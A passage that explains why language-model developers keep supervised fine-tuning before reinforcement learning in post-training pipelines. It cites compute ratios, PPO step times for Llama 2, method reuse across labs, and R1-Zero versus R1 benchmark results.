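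Developers have kept the stages in the same order even though the balance of compute between them has changed greatly. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, an open model from October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Developers still use SFT on selected answers despite doing so much more reinforcement learning, which suggests that SFT is not just a substitute that takes less compute.

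Convenience could also explain much of the pattern. Selected answers can be saved in a file, which staff can inspect, edit to remove overused phrases and emojis as Meta did, and reuse for smaller models. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate text throughout training. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, each PPO step took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps lasted 18 to 37 hours. Generation was about 20 times slower before Meta reorganized how it stored the model. Today's tasks take longer. Lambert cites a production run at Microsoft in which the median attempt at a software-engineering task took 93 minutes. Specialist models are also convenient, since separate teams can train them in parallel and a failed run affects only one model.

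Developers also reuse methods from their own earlier models and from one another. Meta based Llama 3's rounds on Llama 2's, DeepSeek adapted V4's specialist training from its previous model, and several companies adopted Xiaomi's distillation method within the year. A dozen similar pipelines are therefore much weaker evidence that the order is best than a dozen independent findings would be.

These pipelines repeat their steps, so selecting sampled answers can come after reinforcement learning as well as before it. Meta sampled new answers after applying PPO to Llama 2, and DeepSeek drew the selected answers used to train R1 from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

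R1-Zero, which was trained without SFT, is the closest thing to a test of skipping the first step. It scored within two points of the finished R1 on AIME and slightly higher on SimpleQA, but trailed R1 by 41 points on Aider-Polyglot and by 63 on AlpacaEval. The first round of SFT produced a model that scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME. For DeepSeek, SFT seems to have been more useful for readable text and general tasks than for solving mathematics problems.
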